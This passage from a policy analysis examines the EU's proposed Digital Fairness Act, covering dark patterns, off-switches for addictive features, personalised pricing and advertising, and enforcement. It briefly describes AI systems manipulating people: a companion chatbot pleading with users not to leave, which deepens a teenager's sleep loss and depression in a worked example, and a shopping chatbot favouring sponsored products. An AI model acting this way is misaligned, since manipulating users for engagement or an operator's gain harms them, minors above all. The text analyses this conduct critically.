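TikTok also argues that screen time is a poor proxy for harm, according to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, an analysis of its response to a Commission consultation. In that response, the company prefers the term "persuasive design" and says the science of digital addiction is still developing. It is right about screen time, since an evening of cooking lessons can last as long as an evening of crash-diet videos. But that doesn't answer the objection to autoplay and endless feeds, which is that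 they make it harder to stop watching, whatever the videos are about.

Article 5 of the AI Act would be hard to apply to a recommender feed. A recommender can distort behaviour, but it does so through thousands of small choices, and any harm may appear only after months in which school, family and illness have also affected the person. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission assesses whether a platform has dealt with its risks, so it doesn't have to trace one person's illness to one feature.

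### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 and carry over most of its content into a regulation. Each member state has to pass its own law to implement a directive, whereas a regulation applies directly across the EU. According to the proposal, the change would replace 27 sets of national rules, and the old directive predates the attention economy, influencer marketing and in-app purchases.

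The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives enforcement as the more important reason for the change. The Commission currently coordinates national authorities but wants to investigate some cases itself, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly.

| Subject | What the proposal would do |
|---|---|
| **Manipulative design** | Ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances |
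| **Addictive features** | Give users a way to switch them off |
| **Personalised advertising** | Ban profiling-based ads to known minors, and ads that use sensitive data such as health or religion |
| **Personalised prices** | Ban profiling-based prices that are likely to harm people whom the seller knows to be minors or vulnerable |
| **Games** | Ban paid loot boxes for minors and let adults disable them |
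| **Subscriptions** | Stop free trials from becoming paid plans unless the customer actively accepts, and make online cancellation easy |
| **Influencers** | Require the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration" in each paid post |

The ten banned patterns include fake notifications, false claims that a product is almost sold out, pre-ticked boxes and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An authority would not have to prove that a pattern had changed anyone's mind. The broader ban resembles the Digital Services Act's rule on dark patterns, but it would apply to any business with an online interface, including a companion app or a bank. It would also cover practices that the older rule leaves to consumer and data protection law.

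The Commission could add patterns to the list without a new law. Four legal scholars welcome this power and want it to cover offline tricks as well (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a dispute is likely over how far the Commission can extend such bans alone, because EU treaties reserve the essential parts of a law for the Parliament and the Council.

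For large infringements across several countries, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if the turnover is unknown. Companies would have to comply 12 months after the law enters into force, which the blog calls short for redesigning so many websites and apps.

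The act and its enforcement package could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to a Commission estimate reported in Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, an AFP report by Kitson (2026), cites official data showing that people lose €10.3 billion a year to "problematic" digital practices. The savings estimate is probably higher because it includes the value of people's lost time. If so, it depends partly on how the Commission valued an hour of unwanted scrolling and how it decided which hours were unwanted.

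### A switch or a default

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a September 2026 proposal to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use and some interactions with AI. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Digital Fairness Act* that users could disable features whose makers intend them to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably foresee that they would.

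European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, thinks this leaves too much work to users. In its position paper *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), EDRi had asked that features encouraging people to spend time or money be off by default. It also wanted the law to presume that addictive design is unfair when the design removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling.

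Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes EDRi's case in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She reports that the Commission considered turning addictive features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in. This group isn't a representative sample of the public and excludes people who opposed any action, but the figure suggests that many of the rule's likely supporters wanted more than an option to turn the features off.

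She also fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people came to blame privacy law for them. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, likewise warns that one of the proposed rules could become the new cookie banner. Article 29 of the proposal would partly address this by banning interface designs that undermine the new rules. A switch hidden under five menus might violate that article, but an authority would have to decide how many menus are allowed.

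The Commission's case against TikTok gives EDRi's argument some support. The Commission objected there that people could dismiss screen-time tools too easily, and it already recommends that platforms turn off autoplay, streaks and push notifications by default for children, as a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke explains. A switch that turns off autoplay is stronger than a reminder people can swipe away, but it helps only those who look for it. The people who find it hardest to stop scrolling may be the least likely to visit the settings.

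The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, objects to the whole category. Patrick Grady, its head of European technology policy, argues in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. He adds that a law about "excessive" use could equally apply to books and television.

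Grady's point about diagnosis is a good reason to avoid the word "addiction", but a weaker reason to refuse people a switch for autoplay. Someone can want to turn autoplay off without being ill, and anyone who likes it can leave it on. The evidence matters more for EDRi's proposal to turn it off by default, because a default affects everyone who never changes it. But people who wanted autoplay could turn it back on in a few seconds, so the Commission would hardly need the proof that a ban would require.

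### Vulnerable customers, prices and AI agents

The 2005 directive describes vulnerable consumers by "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The proposal adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a person's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, as well as belonging to a group, can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that being vulnerable is apparently "no longer enough". Exhaustion, money worries and loneliness can all affect how people respond to commercial pressure, but a company could argue that ordinary cases aren't grave enough to count.

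The rule on personalised prices has a further gap. If a travel site charges a man more because his searches suggest he has to reach a funeral, his grief might well make him legally vulnerable. But the site breaks the rule only if it knows of his vulnerability with reasonable certainty and the price is reasonably likely to harm him, and the proposal doesn't oblige it to collect more data to find out. This protects privacy, but it also gives sites a reason to avoid learning whether customers are vulnerable, much as California's SB 243 gives companies a reason to avoid learning users' ages.

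The advertising rule is narrower than the plan from the Commission's own impact assessment. That plan would have banned personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities in general. The published version would probably stop a company from using health data to show people with depression an ad for a psychiatrist. It might not stop one from showing an ad for an expensive loan to someone whose late-night balance checks suggest they are short of money, because financial trouble is not among the sensitive categories.

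The proposal also deals with AI agents that act on people's behalf, for example by shopping for them, but Sibony and colleagues leave open whether it would protect consumers well in such cases. An agent may favour products that pay its operator, as the book-selling chatbot favoured its sponsored titles. A shop may also manipulate the agent rather than the person. For example, a false low-stock notice could rush an agent into a purchase even though its owner never saw the page, so rules against deceiving consumers need to specify whether they also cover deceiving consumers' software.

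### Overlap, cost and enforcement

Companies' main objection is that the EU already has enough of these laws. PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a legal analysis from before the proposal, argues that existing consumer, data protection and platform law already partly covers many of the practices. TikTok asked the Commission to exempt very large platforms from any new duty on addictive design, because the Digital Services Act already requires them to reduce such risks. Each additional law costs companies money, since lawyers have to work out which rule applies and designers may have to change the same screen twice.

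In March, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for technology companies, published a joint letter that refers to the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law. Both sides can cite that review, because it found the existing directives still relevant and necessary but also found gaps and legal uncertainty. Researchers who commented for the German Science Media Center shortly before the proposal also saw gaps that a new law could close (Hutmacher, Naderer and colleagues, *Geplante EU-Regeln für gerechte digitale Märkte*, 2026).

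Some scholars think the old law went further than regulators realised. *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* argues that courts should read the 2005 directive, supported by the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, as already prohibiting features that hook users. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but says it has spread anyway. Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for consumer protection, has cited data indicating that 97% of popular platforms use dark patterns. If so many platforms use designs that are often illegal, a short list of clear bans is worthwhile even if it partly duplicates existing law.

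Overlap can still weaken enforcement if each authority waits for another, or if a company can argue that it is facing the wrong law. Sibony and colleagues want clearer wording on the scope of the Digital Fairness Act. They call its title a misnomer because the act would also govern a salesman in a furniture shop. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on the Digital Services Act, takes the consumers' side, arguing that that act is not enough and that the new law should blacklist unacceptable manipulative and addictive designs.

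Consumer organisations broadly support the proposal. Agustín Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) called it a "much-needed tool" for giving people back control of their time and money. BEUC had asked for more in *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), including a duty of fairness "by design and by default" and a new definition of the average consumer that reflects how vulnerable anyone can be online. Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, told AFP that the ban on dark patterns does not go far enough for financial services, and that firms could still pay influencers to promote risky investments.

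The Commission presents the act as a way to give people the same protection online as offline, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). But it also wants to avoid disrupting businesses, and the result is milder than some of its earlier ideas. In early 2025, officials were considering turning addictive features off by default, according to a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. The group also accuses technology companies and their associations of working to weaken or halt the act. The timing is consistent with that accusation but doesn't show that the lobbying changed the Commission's plans.

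### One guilt-inducing goodbye under both laws

Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it replies that it exists only for her and begs her not to leave. The table compares an adult who stays another minute with a 15-year-old who has received such pleas every night for months, lost a lot of sleep and become severely depressed.

| Test | The adult | The 15-year-old |
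|---|---|---|
| **AI Act: manipulative technique** | Probably | Probably |
| **AI Act: impaired decision** | Doubtful, because she can see the plea and refuse it | More likely |
| **AI Act: distorted behaviour** | Very slight | Yes, if the pleas kept the child awake |
| **AI Act: significant harm** | No | Yes, if evidence connects the illness with the app |
| **AI Act: vulnerability rule** | No | Age qualifies, but the harm still needs proof |
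| **Digital Fairness Act: manipulative interface** | Arguable | Stronger |
| **Digital Fairness Act: banned patterns** | Perhaps, if the app keeps pleading after a refusal | The same |
| **Digital Fairness Act: off switch** | Probably required | Probably required |

The adult's case fails under Article 5 mainly because it doesn't show significant harm. In the farewell study, such a plea kept people in the conversation less than half a minute longer than a friendly goodbye did. A million such pleas might gain the company a lot of attention without significantly harming any user. The teenager's case is much stronger, but it depends on the same question of causation that makes the American lawsuits hard to win.

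Under the Digital Fairness Act, an authority could act in the adult's case, because continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice consumer law protects. The authority wouldn't need to show that she had bought anything or been harmed, but it would still have to persuade a court that the plea was likely to manipulate consumers. The company could reply that most people recognise the tactic and end the conversation anyway.

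Article 17 fits more directly. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a report on a leaked draft, describes it as covering AI systems that simulate personal relationships to prolong an interaction, and the published proposal includes some AI interactions among its addictive features. The company would therefore probably have to let users turn the pleading off. This is an odd remedy, because users first have to recognise the pleading as a product feature instead of the character's personality. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies will treat the switch as a defence, and wants the law to make clear that a manipulative feature can be illegal even when people can disable it.

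The KIDS Act would go further for children. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that companion apps open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rule would also cover general chatbots. Roeingh asks how a company can test for a harm that may emerge only over time. A company can quickly count its chatbot's pleas, but it would have to follow children for months to learn whether those pleas had made them dependent.

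The blacklist in the Digital Fairness Act would be simpler to enforce. If the Parliament and the Council keep the Commission's power to extend it, the Commission could add pleas that discourage people from leaving a conversation. To check whether a chatbot makes such pleas, an authority would only have to say goodbye to it and read the reply.
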